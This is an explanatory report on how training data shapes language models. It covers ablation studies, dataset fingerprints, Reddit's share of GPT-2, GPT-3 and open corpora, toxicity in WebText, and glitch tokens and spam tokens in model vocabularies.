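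The model trained on older text did worse on standard tests, but the gap roughly halved when the team removed questions that would have been anachronistic in 1930. Levine and colleagues suspect that scanning errors and a different mix of subjects explain much of the rest. The model also had information about the United Nations, which shows that some later text had slipped into the corpus.

Models compared to isolate the effect of training data should also be at the same stage of training. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918 and compares them only with modern base models, because an assistant's post-training would add another difference besides the pretraining text.

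### Removing one part of the corpus

An ablation compares models whose training text differs in only one part. In one test, Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences in which a negation permits a word such as "anymore". When trained on the full text, their largest model preferred correct sentences like "I'm not playing anymore" to incorrect ones like "I'm playing anymore" in 86% of pairs. When trained without those sentences, it did so in 54%, close to the 50% it would get by guessing.

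The same approach worked much less well for facts. The team removed sentences that name both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and often those that name only one. Accuracy on the facts the corpus covered fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Some answers improved, because the model was more likely to name Prague as the Czech capital after the Warsaw sentences were removed. A small effect doesn't show that the removed text was unimportant, because the remaining text may supply the same information and the filter may have missed some sentences.

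An ablation also has to keep everything else equal, including the amount of text, which fell in Kandpal and colleagues' experiment. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) keeps the number of tokens the same by swapping individual pronouns in place. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), each retrained model starts from the same initial parameters as the original and receives the text in the same order. One control removed sentences that share many words with the test sentences and showed that similar wording alone doesn't make a sentence causally important. This result is probably the best direct evidence against inferring causes from a text search.

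The main drawback of ablation is that every new question requires another training run. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes a check on whether leaked test questions had inflated a result. The leaks affected 0.13% of the documents, but the check required training models with 1.34 billion parameters from scratch on 70 billion tokens. Most ablations therefore use small models, and their results may not carry over to large ones.

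### One phrase, several explanations

Suppose a chatbot opens its solutions to maths problems with "Okay, let's see", and a search shows that many worked solutions in its corpus open with "Okay". The phrase could come from the corpus, but it could also come from the prompt (including hidden instructions added by the company), from web pages the chatbot looked up while answering, or from post-training.

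Running the model without its search tools rules out retrieved web pages as the source of a habit. Repeating the question in several neutral wordings, without the hidden instructions, rules out the prompt. To rule out post-training, researchers need the base model, and it can be hard to compare the two versions on the same prompts. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish when given prompts in chat format, so the two versions had to receive different prompts. On questions that invite introspection, "experience" appeared in 15% of the base model's answers and 35% of the assistant's. Post-training may well have amplified a word that the base model already used, in which case pretraining text and post-training each explain part of the habit.

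If the base model also uses the phrase, pretraining is the likely source, but identifying which part of the text is responsible requires changing the text. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports such a test for "Okay", which opens 82.5% of a set of 148,607 worked solutions. When researchers started a solution with "Okay", Olmo-3-7B gave a comma a 0.67 probability of coming next after ordinary pretraining. After training on 10 billion more tokens from the original mix, that probability rounded to 1.00, and the model typically continued with "let's see". A model trained instead on an edited mix, which gave "Okay" a different role, used the word at the start of a paragraph to begin a question.

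Counting phrases would have missed part of this effect. Only 13 of the solutions opened with "Hmm", but after training on the original mix, the model also continued "Hmm" with "let's see".

In other cases the cause is post-training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Two thirds of the mentions came from the 2.5% of answers that used an optional "Nerdy" personality, whereas a general trend on the web would have affected all kinds of answers. OpenAI then examined the reward it had used to train this personality and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward tended to favour outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" over other outputs for the same task. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, so removing the prompt would not have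 revealed the cause. OpenAI did not report a training run that differed only in this reward, which would have been the most direct test.

### Fingerprints in generated text

A model's output can also carry traces of how its developers prepared the corpus. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a small language model to identify which corpus a text came from. Although the makers of C4, FineWeb and a third Common Crawl dataset, RefinedWeb, used similar filtering rules and deduplication, the classifier was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With only C4 and FineWeb to choose from, it was right about 88% of the time, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%.

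To find out which features the classifier relied on, they changed the texts and trained it again:

| Version of the C4 and FineWeb texts | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o-mini, same format | 83.2% |
| Line breaks and list markers removed | 72.4% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o-mini, little formatting | 66.0% |
| Word counts only | 63.5% |

Formatting matters a lot, but the corpora also differ in vocabulary and subject matter. DCLM-Baseline, whose text-extraction program often puts blank lines between sentences, was the easiest corpus to recognise. FineWeb-Edu stands out for its text on science and education.

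Mansour and Heckel then generated text with three base models, each trained on a different one of these corpora (RefinedWeb, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu). A classifier trained only on the original corpora identified the correct corpus for 89.15% of the generated texts and 89.76% of the original texts. In a two-way test, accuracy was 97.4% for text from base models and 89.1% for text from post-trained versions, so post-training weakened the fingerprints but did not remove them. Islam and Zaman cite a related experiment by Minder and colleagues, in which changes to pretraining still had effects after identical post-training.

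The method is limited when two corpora contain the same sources in different proportions. Suppose one corpus is 55% forum posts and 45% news, and the other is the reverse. A classifier that recognises forum posts perfectly does best by assigning them all to the first corpus and all the news to the second, but it is still right only 55% of the time.

### What outsiders can infer about closed models

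Without the corpus or the model's parameters, outsiders cannot search the training text, compute influence scores or run an ablation, but they can still look for memorised text. If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage with its search tools off, that passage was almost certainly in its training data, though this doesn't reveal which website the copy came from. Open corpora can also serve as rough substitutes for the training corpus, since Kandpal and colleagues found that facts rare in one corpus are mostly rare in others. A published tokenizer's vocabulary gives clues to the text behind it, and the dates to which a model assigns the highest probability give clues to the text's age.

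A model's output can sometimes also reveal how much of its training data came from each source. Mansour and Heckel generated 2,048 texts from each of two models with known data mixtures, starting each text from a random token, and used a classifier to sort the texts by source. The shares were close to the true mixture for most sources, although the classifier confused some Common Crawl text with C4. The method requires samples of every likely source and a model that generates free-form text from a single token. Assistants tend to respond to a single random token with a greeting, so the method doesn't transfer directly to most closed models.

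Comparing assistants with each other is easier. On prompts from OpenHermes, a public set of training dialogues, the small classifier could not tell GPT-4o from DeepSeek-V3 (48.7% error), and a much stronger classifier still got 30% wrong. The two models were easier to tell apart on prompts from two other public sets. Mansour and Heckel suggest that DeepSeek's post-training data included GPT-4o's answers to the OpenHermes prompts. To test whether this could make the models so similar, they trained a Qwen model on 30,000 of GPT-4o's answers. The strong classifier's accuracy at telling Qwen from GPT-4o fell from 97.4% to 79.8%. This makes the explanation plausible, but confirming it would require DeepSeek's training data.

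## How much of a model's training text comes from Reddit, and what does it pass on?

Reddit is a discussion site divided into forums called subreddits. Users post links or text, comment on each other's posts, and vote posts and comments up or down. A post's score, or karma, is roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes.

In June 2026, two Semafor journalists asked Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, how much of the output of Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT originates on the site. Huffman answered "a lot", but said that the AI companies don't tell Reddit how much. He recalled that OpenAI's last public research paper, from around the time of GPT-2 or GPT-3, had put Reddit at about a third of the training set (PPC Land, 2026).

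Neither the GPT-2 paper nor the GPT-3 paper reports how much of the training text came from Reddit. Reddit mattered a great deal to both models, but mainly as a source of links rather than text.

Reddit can affect a model in several ways that people often confuse. A developer can train the model on Reddit posts and comments, or on the web pages that Reddit posts link to. In either case, the developer can use votes as a measure of quality when choosing posts or links. A finished chatbot can also look up a Reddit thread while it answers a question, which involves no training.

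### What the GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers report

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a corpus called WebText. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues explain that much of Common Crawl was unintelligible and that checking a whole web crawl by hand would have cost too much. They relied on Reddit's users instead, collecting the outside pages linked from posts with at least three karma, which they took as a hint that other people had found the link interesting, educational or just funny. This gave them 45 million links, none from after December 2017. Removing duplicates, Wikipedia articles and some junk left slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text.

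So Reddit's users chose nearly all of GPT-2's training text but wrote very little of it. If someone posted a link to a newspaper article about a flood, the article went into WebText and the argument underneath the post did not. (Some Reddit text probably reached the tokenizer, since a few Reddit usernames are single tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary.)

For GPT-3, OpenAI collected links over a longer period and called the result WebText2. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, list how much text they had from each source and how heavily they used it:

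| Source | Tokens available | Share of available tokens | Share of training mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 82% | 60% |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 4% | 22% |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2% | 8% |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 0.6% | 3% |

WebText2 makes up a much larger share of the training mix than of the available text because OpenAI considered it better than the Common Crawl pages and repeated it. The 22% is approximate, since the paper also reports that training made 2.9 passes through WebText2, which works out to about 18% of the 300 billion training tokens.

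Huffman's "third" therefore doesn't fit either model. Nearly all of GPT-2's training text came from pages that Reddit users linked to, but almost none of it was text they wrote on Reddit. Linked pages made up about a fifth of GPT-3's training text. The Common Crawl portion presumably included some pages from reddit.com, but the paper gives no breakdown by site. PPC Land nevertheless treats Huffman's figure as a benchmark that publishers could use when they negotiate over their own text. That argument would need a figure for text that Reddit hosts, which excludes the outside articles its users link to.

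### Reddit links as a standard of good text

Reddit also influenced the 60% of GPT-3's mix that came from Common Crawl. Brown and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish WebText, Wikipedia and books from unfiltered Common Crawl pages. The classifier then gave every Common Crawl page a score s between 0 and 1, and the filter kept the page with this probability:

P(keep) = (2 − s)⁻⁹

A page with a score of 1 was always kept. The chance of being kept was about 42% at a score of 0.9, less than 3% at 0.5, and one in 512 at 0. So a page that no Reddit user had ever linked to could get into the corpus fairly easily if its wording resembled that of pages Reddit users had linked to, Wikipedia, or a book.

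OpenAI did not release WebText, so other researchers built substitutes from the same kind of links. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) describes a reconstruction of the GPT-3 filter that takes a third of its good examples from one such substitute, OpenWebText. The reconstructed filter separated the good examples from ordinary Common Crawl text with 91.7% accuracy, using only short sequences of words.

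*The Pile* (2021) relied on Reddit links even more. It first tried using its whole corpus as the good examples, but the resulting classifier was not sensitive enough, so it switched to OpenWebText2 alone. For its Common Crawl portion, "good" therefore meant similar to pages with some karma on Reddit. Its filter was gentler than OpenAI's, with an exponent of −3 instead of −9, and kept 24% of the pages. The paper reports that an exponent of −9 would have kept 6%.

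Corpus builders kept using Reddit this way after WebText. Reddit is not a separate source among the six in Olmo 3's pretraining mix, but Ettinger and colleagues trained their quality classifier partly on answers from a subreddit for simple explanations, following an earlier filter called DCLM. Reddit can therefore affect a corpus without being listed as one of its sources.

### How much Reddit text is in open corpora

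Some developers do train on the posts and comments themselves. The first OLMo models used a corpus called Dolma, and *OLMo* (2024) lists 377 million Reddit documents in it, totaling 80 billion tokens. Dolma has about three trillion tokens, so Reddit's share is somewhat under 3%.

The Reddit documents in Dolma average only about 210 tokens because each one is a single post or comment. *Dolma* (2024) reports that test models did better with these separate pieces than with comments joined into partial or full threads. A model trained this way has to predict a reply without seeing the comment it answers, so it can learn how people on Reddit write but less about how they respond to each other.

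The developers of Falcon, a family of models from 2023, added Reddit conversations to make the models better at dialogue, even though their earlier experiments had shown no benefit from adding selected conversations, books or technical text to well-filtered web pages. A Reddit thread is a tree, in which several people may answer the same comment and then get answers of their own. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes a change to the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens it can use, so that it predicts each reply from the comments above it in the same branch and ignores the other branches. This let the team train on every path through a thread without copying the shared comments.

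More recent corpora still contain Reddit text, but it can be hard to tell how much. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a training mix that groups Reddit with OpenWebText and other material in a category called "crawl++". OpenWebText consists of pages linked from Reddit, so even an exact percentage for the category wouldn't give the share of text written on Reddit itself.

Olmo 3's Reddit text is very different, because GPT-4o-mini turned the threads into multiple-choice questions. Ettinger and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of posts and comments from subreddits on academic subjects. The resulting questions made up 5.9% of the 100 billion tokens they trained Olmo 3 on after the main pretraining stage. That is only about 0.1% of all the model's training text, but it came near the end of training.

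To test it, the team trained a partly finished model on 10 billion more tokens, half of them Reddit questions and half web pages, and compared it with one that received only web pages. The Reddit version scored three points higher on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. But MMLU is itself a multiple-choice test, and the comparison didn't include multiple-choice questions made from another source, so the gain could come from what people wrote on Reddit, from practice with the format, or from GPT-4o-mini's own knowledge. I'd be surprised if much of Reddit's tone survived the rewriting.

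### Licences since 2024 and what companies don't disclose

For years anyone could download Reddit's posts in bulk. PPC Land has traced how this changed. Reddit ended free access to its programming interface for outside apps in June 2023. It licensed its data to Google in February 2024, reportedly for about $60 million a year, and reached an agreement with OpenAI that May. In July 2024 it changed its robots.txt file, after which Google was effectively the only search engine that could index recent posts. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic, alleging that the company's crawler visited the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic publicly said it had stopped.

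Licensing is still a small part of Reddit's business. It brought in $36 million in the last quarter of 2025, compared with $690 million from advertising.

Researchers' access to Reddit has become uneven. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) used Reddit's own programme for researchers and could get posts only up to April 2024. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) uses posts up to November 2025, collected from Reddit's interface and from Pushshift, a separate archive of the site. As with newspapers, companies with a licence can presumably train on recent threads that open corpora lack.

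Nobody outside the companies knows how much Reddit text GPT-6, Gemini 4 or the current Claude models were trained on. Google and OpenAI also haven't disclosed whether they use the licensed posts mostly for pretraining, for post-training or for looking things up. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) used the vocabularies of OpenAI's tokenizers to estimate that 62.6% of the data used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code and that 39% of the data for GPT-4o's was not in English. But these categories don't separate Reddit comments from other English web pages.

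### Threads that a chatbot looks up

Search Engine Journal's *Reddit CEO Says LLMs ‘Would Not Exist’ Without Reddit Data* covers another interview, in which Huffman called Reddit one of the largest sources of training data and, in the same answer, the most cited platform across all models. The second claim may well be true, but it is about retrieval rather than training.

The number of times a chatbot cites Reddit can't be used to estimate Reddit's share of its training text. When a chatbot with a search tool answers a question about quiet dishwashers, for example, the tool may fetch a Reddit thread and add its text to the prompt. The model uses that text for this one answer, and its parameters don't change. It can therefore cite a thread posted after its training cutoff, and it can cite Reddit constantly even if its training text contained no Reddit posts. A model trained on millions of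 Reddit comments won't cite any of them when its search tool is off.

If a bad answer comes from a joke in a retrieved thread, the company can change its search ranking the same day, but a model may keep repeating a joke from its training text until someone trains it further.

### Who writes on Reddit, and what votes select

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* cites research by the Pew Research Center and others showing that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated. The skew was probably stronger when OpenAI collected WebText. Huffman described the early users to Semafor as "basically all 20some dudes", and thought the site's awkward design had put off most other people. Reddit now has 127 million daily users, so a corpus that uses links from before 2018 represents a narrower group than the site does today.

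A survey of users doesn't exactly describe the people who wrote a corpus, since many people read Reddit without posting. Posts can still come from many different people. The r/ChatGPT dataset has 137,154 posts by 89,346 people, so at least 65% of the posts were their author's first in the dataset. This is only one subreddit with an unusual subject, and the dataset leaves out very short posts and those with almost no comments.

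The users' demographics affect WebText differently, because the users chose its pages rather than writing them. A young American man may well link to an article by an elderly Japanese woman, but people mostly link to what interests them, so pages that didn't interest Reddit's users had little chance of getting three karma.

Votes are also an odd measure of quality. A link needs only a few voters to reach three karma, and they are usually members of the subreddit where it appears. A false story about vaccines can easily reach three karma among people who already believe it. The threshold removes links that nobody liked, including a lot of spam, but it doesn't measure accuracy.

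A high score is more informative within a single thread, because readers are comparing answers to the same question. *When AI Gives Advice* compares chatbots' answers with human advice from the same thread, using the top-scoring comment and one at the 90th percentile. Even within a thread, early comments have more time to collect votes, and readers may upvote a joke over a useful reply.

People manipulate votes too. Reddit cancels nearly two million inauthentic votes a day, according to PPC Land, and spammers sometimes build up karma with normal posts before they start advertising. More recent posts also include text from chatbots. Huffman said most of it is pasted in by ordinary users. Reddit allows this, he said, and relies on other users to vote it down. Developers who train on new Reddit posts as a sample of human writing will get some AI writing too, and votes will remove only the part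 that readers recognise or dislike.

### Toxicity in WebText and in the models' output

The most detailed study of what Reddit links brought into a corpus is *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), which concerns base models that are now very old. The researchers obtained both WebText and its open replica and scored every document with Perspective API, a commercial program that estimates the probability that a text is toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. They counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic.

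By this measure 4.3% of WebText was toxic, compared with 2.1% of the replica, even though OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive subreddits from WebText. The two corpora cover different periods and share only about 29% of their documents, which may explain part of the gap. Gehman and colleagues consider both rates in line with earlier estimates of 0.1% to 3% for abusive content online, although WebText's rate is above that range.

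OpenAI hadn't kept the web addresses with the text, but the replica had them, so the researchers could look up where on Reddit people had shared each page. About 212,000 of the replica's 8 million documents came from links on subreddits that Reddit had since banned or quarantined (put behind a warning). At least 63,000 documents from such subreddits were also in WebText. About 40,000 of those had been shared on r/The_Donald, a quarantined forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and 4,000 on r/WhiteRights, a banned one. The WebText figures are minimums because the researchers could trace only the documents that the two corpora share.

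Pages linked from banned subreddits were considerably more toxic on average than the rest, though such a link can lead to an ordinary news report that may also have been popular elsewhere on Reddit. At least 272,000 of the shared documents came from news sites rated low or mixed for reliability, and less reliable sites tended to have a higher proportion of toxic pages.

The researchers then tested what models would write. They took about 100,000 sentences from the replica, cut each one in half, and had five models continue the first half 25 times, with up to 20 tokens each time. This table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic:

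| Model | Main training text | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | Books | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-2 (small version) | Reddit-linked pages | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-3 | Common Crawl, Reddit-linked pages, books, Wikipedia | 50% | 87% |
| CTRL, set to write web text | Several labelled sources | 50% | 85% |
| CTRL, set to write like Wikipedia | Several labelled sources | 44% | 82% |

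GPT-2 gave toxic responses to harmless prompts far less than 48% of the time, because 48% is the chance of at least one toxic result in 25 attempts. If every prompt carried the same risk, that would correspond to about 2.6% per attempt. Some prompts were much riskier than others, so the true average must be higher than 2.6%.

The "non-toxic" prompts weren't typical text either. The researchers chose half of their sentences from the toxic end of the scale, but only about 22,000 of the first halves were toxic. More than a third of the non-toxic prompts must therefore be the openings of sentences that later turned toxic. Some ended in phrases such as "full of" that an insult could easily follow.

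The comparison between models also weakens the case for blaming Reddit. GPT-1, trained on books, did worse on toxicity than GPT-2. It also reached high toxicity sooner when the models wrote without a prompt, and Gehman and colleagues connect this with a high level of toxicity in the books it was trained on.

When they trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic documents from the replica, the share of harmless prompts that got a toxic continuation fell from 48% to 23%. Further training on toxic documents raised it to 77%. Blocking a list of swearwords only reduced it from 48% to 43%. The experiment shows that toxic training text is a cause of toxic output, but because both sets of documents came from Reddit links, it can't show whether Reddit text has an effect of its own.

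Perspective API makes mistakes that affect all of these figures. It tends to overrate the toxicity of African American English and of sentences that mention a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man". The researchers agreed with it on 88% of sampled web documents, but on only 80% of sampled GPT-2 output.

### Is there a "Reddit voice"?

There is very little evidence for the suggestion by Ben Smith, one of the journalists who interviewed Huffman, that the language of these models is largely the language of Reddit. GPT-2 learned mostly from pages that Reddit users hadn't written, and their writing makes up less than 3% of Dolma, the one recent corpus with a clear figure. The bullet points and formal explanations that Mahapatra found in assistants' output don't look much like a comment thread, and post-training also has a large effect on style.

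As in the knuckle-cracking example, though, a small source can dominate the output when the prompt resembles it. A base model trained on Dolma should therefore sound most like Reddit when it continues the opening of a typical Reddit post, and hardly like it at all when it continues a legal contract. This prediction follows from the training objective, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

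The models needed for such a test already exist. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 corpora, including a later version of Dolma with and without its Reddit portion. They used 14 model sizes, up to about a billion parameters, and three random starting points, and released everything. They wanted to know whether results from small models can predict which corpus will be best for a larger one, so they scored the models on ten multiple-choice tests and did not report a separate result for the Reddit pair. Scores on those tests could differ by a couple of points between runs on the same corpus, and multiple-choice tests can't detect tone of voice. Someone could generate text from both sets of models and check whether a classifier can tell the two sets of text apart, as Mansour and Heckel did for whole corpora. The three starting points would help separate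 a real effect of Reddit from chance differences between runs.

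## How do spam, usernames and scanning errors end up in model output?

In early 2023, anyone using ChatGPT could see how a few Reddit usernames affected its output. When people asked it to repeat one of them, " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". The problem began in the tokenizer. Developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary from a sample of text, and junk in that sample can take up places in the vocabulary.

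### How a string earns its own token

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes (for English, single letters) as its tokens. It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size.

Suppose the sample contains "the" six times, "hen" four times and the username "zyx" seven times, all seven on one web page. The algorithm makes these merges:

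| Step | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h + e | 10 | he |
| 2 | z + y (tied with y + x) | 7 | zy |
| 3 | zy + x | 7 | zyx |
| 4 | t + he | 6 | the |
| 5 | he + n | 4 | hen |

If the vocabulary has room for only three new tokens, the username gets one and "the" does not. In a real sample, "the" would easily be common enough to get a token, but a real vocabulary has room for tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the candidates for the last places are all fairly rare. The algorithm counts occurrences and ignores how many pages they come from, so a string repeated many times on one page can be chosen over a word that appears once on each of many pages.

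The token "zy" stays in the vocabulary after "zyx" is added. The tokenizer applies the merges to new text in the same order, so it always turns "zyx" into one token, and the model receives "zy" only when another word contains it.

The same thing happens in real vocabularies. In *From Where Words Come*, Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026) trained an ordinary byte-pair tokenizer on program code. Its first 5,000 merges included "FHIR" and "HPFHIRConstants", which came from a single project. StarCoder2, a published code model, has a token that is probably a long variable name, built around the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum" and containing a typing error. Other code is unlikely to contain that exact string, even if it uses the same placeholder.

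A useless token does little harm until someone types its string. The model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them when the token appears in the text. If the developers build the tokenizer and then filter out the page with "zyx", the token stays in the vocabulary but its embedding stays close to its random start. Training also pushes the probability of producing "zyx" towards zero, because "zyx" is never the right next token. The model could probably handle z, y and x as separate letters, but the tokenizer combines them into one token.

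### SolidGoldMagikarp and the counting forum

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found these tokens, now usually called glitch tokens, by accident. They were sorting the token embeddings of GPT models into clusters of related words and looking up the token nearest the centre of each cluster. The same odd strings kept turning up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", even though they were unrelated to the words in the cluster. In the open model GPT-J, many of them were among the tokens closest to the average embedding of the whole vocabulary.

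Rumbelow and Watkins then asked models to repeat the strings. ChatGPT turned " TheNitromeFan" into "182" and " guiActiveUn" into "reception", and it stopped when given most of the others. Replies from an early version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions included claims that it couldn't hear, insults, and "You are a banana." The model sometimes gave different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0, which should make the output fixed. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several continuations were almost equally likely, so tiny rounding errors determined which one the model produced.

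To find more cases, they asked the GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. It failed to repeat a few thousand. They gave those to ChatGPT in lists of 50, and it failed to repeat 374. About 241 of these were fragments of ordinary words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website". The other 133 or so produced the strange behaviour.

Many of the strings look like text from the back ends of online shops or the logs of computer games. SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan and several others are the usernames of people on r/counting, a subreddit whose members count upward by posting successive numbers. A reader of the post *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* pointed to the code of a bot that updates the subreddit's "Hall of Counters", a leaderboard of the most active members. The names could have come from Reddit, from a copy of the leaderboard on a code-sharing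 site, or from both. Only OpenAI could check, because it has not published the sample of text used to build the tokenizer.

The token numbers support the idea that these strings appeared repeatedly as whole units. Token numbers follow the order of the merges. " TheNitrome" is number 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is 42,090, while "oreAndOnline", "InstoreAndOnline" and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" are numbers 40,240 to 40,242. When a fragment rarely occurs outside the longer string, the algorithm completes the string almost immediately after making the fragment.

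Rumbelow and Watkins suggested, as a possible and partial explanation, that the strings were common in the sample used to build the tokenizer but rare or absent in the training text. A commenter on the post added the point about embeddings that never change, and counted 99 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary that never occur in OpenWebText. OpenWebText is a replica of GPT-2's training text, so the count for the original may differ. By 14 February 2023, ChatGPT no longer malfunctioned on these strings, apparently because OpenAI had patched it, but the older GPT-3 model still did.

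### Finding glitch tokens without luck

In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Land and Bartolo describe a systematic search for under-trained tokens. They start with tokens that the model can't have learned, such as spare vocabulary entries that developers reserve and never use. They compare the numbers that represent every other token in the model with those of the spare entries, and select the most similar 2% of the vocabulary. They then prompt the model to repeat each of these candidates, and count a candidate as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1% where it should come next.

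Land and Bartolo typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary. They confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, although all three models use essentially the same vocabulary. The fault therefore depends on a model's training text as well as the token. The first part of the search requires the model's parameters, so outsiders can only test a closed model's tokens by prompting it, as Rumbelow and Watkins did.

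Other counts are much higher because they use a looser definition. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) counts a token as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By that definition, 12% to 20% of the vocabulary fails in ten open models, including the recent Qwen3.8-27B. Many of those failures have nothing to do with web junk, since counting letters is hard for a model that doesn't receive them separately. Some do matter in practice, though. One model described an icon library when the user wrote "fort awesome", but a fort-building game for "fortawesome", which is a single token. The paper also cites user reports of glitches in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, so the problem did not end with the 2023 patch.

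### Spam in GPT-4o's Chinese vocabulary

OpenAI gave GPT-4o a new and larger vocabulary, with many more Chinese tokens. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, had a team of Chinese speakers label every token in it that is longer than two Chinese characters. They judged 773 of these tokens, or 46.6%, to be polluted:

| Category | Tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens |
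|---|---|---|
| Online gambling | 459 | 27.7% |
| Adult content | 219 | 13.2% |
| Online video | 47 | 2.8% |
| Odd or meaningless phrases | 34 | 2.1% |
| Unofficial online games | 14 | 0.8% |

The labels partly depend on what a Google search returned. "Green grass" counts as adult content because it is also the name of a pornographic app, and the video category includes ordinary phrases such as "watch online". But pornography and gambling alone make up about 41%, so a stricter definition wouldn't change the overall result much.

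The vocabularies of most Chinese developers look far cleaner, with a share of 1.0% for Qwen and 0.17% for DeepSeek. The share was zero for GPT-4, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may indicate a clean corpus. I doubt that the zero means much, because GPT-4's vocabulary has very few long Chinese tokens that could have been spam. Llama 3's vocabulary combines about 100,000 tokens from the OpenAI tokenizer that GPT-4 uses with 28,000 new ones, and the paper's percentages imply that it has only about 104 long Chinese tokens in total.

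GPT-4o correctly repeated 54.2% of the polluted tokens, compared with 96.0% of normal Chinese tokens, and correctly explained the meaning of 43.7%, compared with 88.0%. GPT-4 Turbo, whose older vocabulary splits the same phrases into several shorter tokens, repeated all of them. This is good evidence that most of the failures come from encoding each phrase as a single token, rather than from refusals to repeat indecent phrases. Later models with GPT-4o's vocabulary had the same weakness, including GPT-4.1, which repeated 51.7%. GPT-5 also used that vocabulary at release.

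It is less clear how training left these tokens in this state. When GPT-4o received one spam phrase, it often produced another, which suggests it had at least learned which phrases occur together. Zhang and colleagues think the phrases were common in the pretraining data but absent from the post-training data. They illustrate this with a Chinese news page from the open corpus mC4 that has normal articles in the middle and spam at the top and bottom, where one gambling phrase appears 67 times. OpenAI may instead have built the tokenizer from unfiltered text and removed most of the spam before pretraining. Both explanations fit the results, and a single page isn't enough evidence to choose between them.

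Glitch tokens come from too little training on a string, but junk also seems to leave traces when a model trains on it too much. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) examined the output weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B and found clusters of objectionable words so prominent that the words probably appeared very often in its training data.

### Estimating hidden data from token numbers

Because byte-pair encoding makes frequent merges first, a token's number is a rough guide to how common the string was in the tokenizer's sample. *Data Mixture Inference* used the order of merges to estimate the shares of whole languages. Zhang and colleagues tried to do it for single phrases, with a formula based on Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank:

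F(i) = eᵃ · iᵇ

F is the frequency of token number i, and a and b are constants fitted to open corpora. If b were exactly −1, token 100,000 would be half as frequent as token 50,000. Real tokens scatter widely around the curve, so the researchers fitted upper and lower bounds as well as a middle line.

When the bounds were fitted on one corpus and tested on the polluted tokens of another, at least 96% of the tokens fell within them for three of the four corpora. For Dolma, only 60% to 69% did. On mC4, the middle line gave an estimate of 3.13% for the polluted share of the Chinese text, while a manual check gave 2.14%. The estimate was the right order of magnitude but too high by almost half, and the estimates for separate kinds of spam were less accurate.

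The paper's best-known figure is its estimate that 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese pretraining text consists of web pages containing the Chinese name of a Japanese pornographic actress, which is token 185,946 in the model's vocabulary. According to the formula, the name itself makes up 0.000085% of the Chinese text. The researchers collected web pages that contain the name, measured its share of the text on them, and divided the first share by the second to get 0.5%. This implies that the name makes up about 0.017% of the text on a typical page. If the pages in OpenAI's data used the name twice as densely, the estimate would be 0.25%.

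To check the figure, Zhang and colleagues mixed such pages into The Pile at 0.5% and trained a new tokenizer. The name became token 181,497, close to its place in GPT-4o's vocabulary, and other proportions gave clearly different numbers. This is limited support for the figure, because The Pile is mostly English, while the 0.5% is supposed to be a share of Chinese text, and because the test used the same kind of pages as the estimate. More importantly, a vocabulary reflects only the text used to train the tokenizer, and SolidGoldMagikarp suggests that the model's own training text may be quite different.

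The paper also states that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese word for "hello", which is token 188,633. However, the two token numbers are so close that the formula must give nearly equal frequencies. The factor of 2.6 seems to come from weighting by length, since the name has five characters and the greeting has two.

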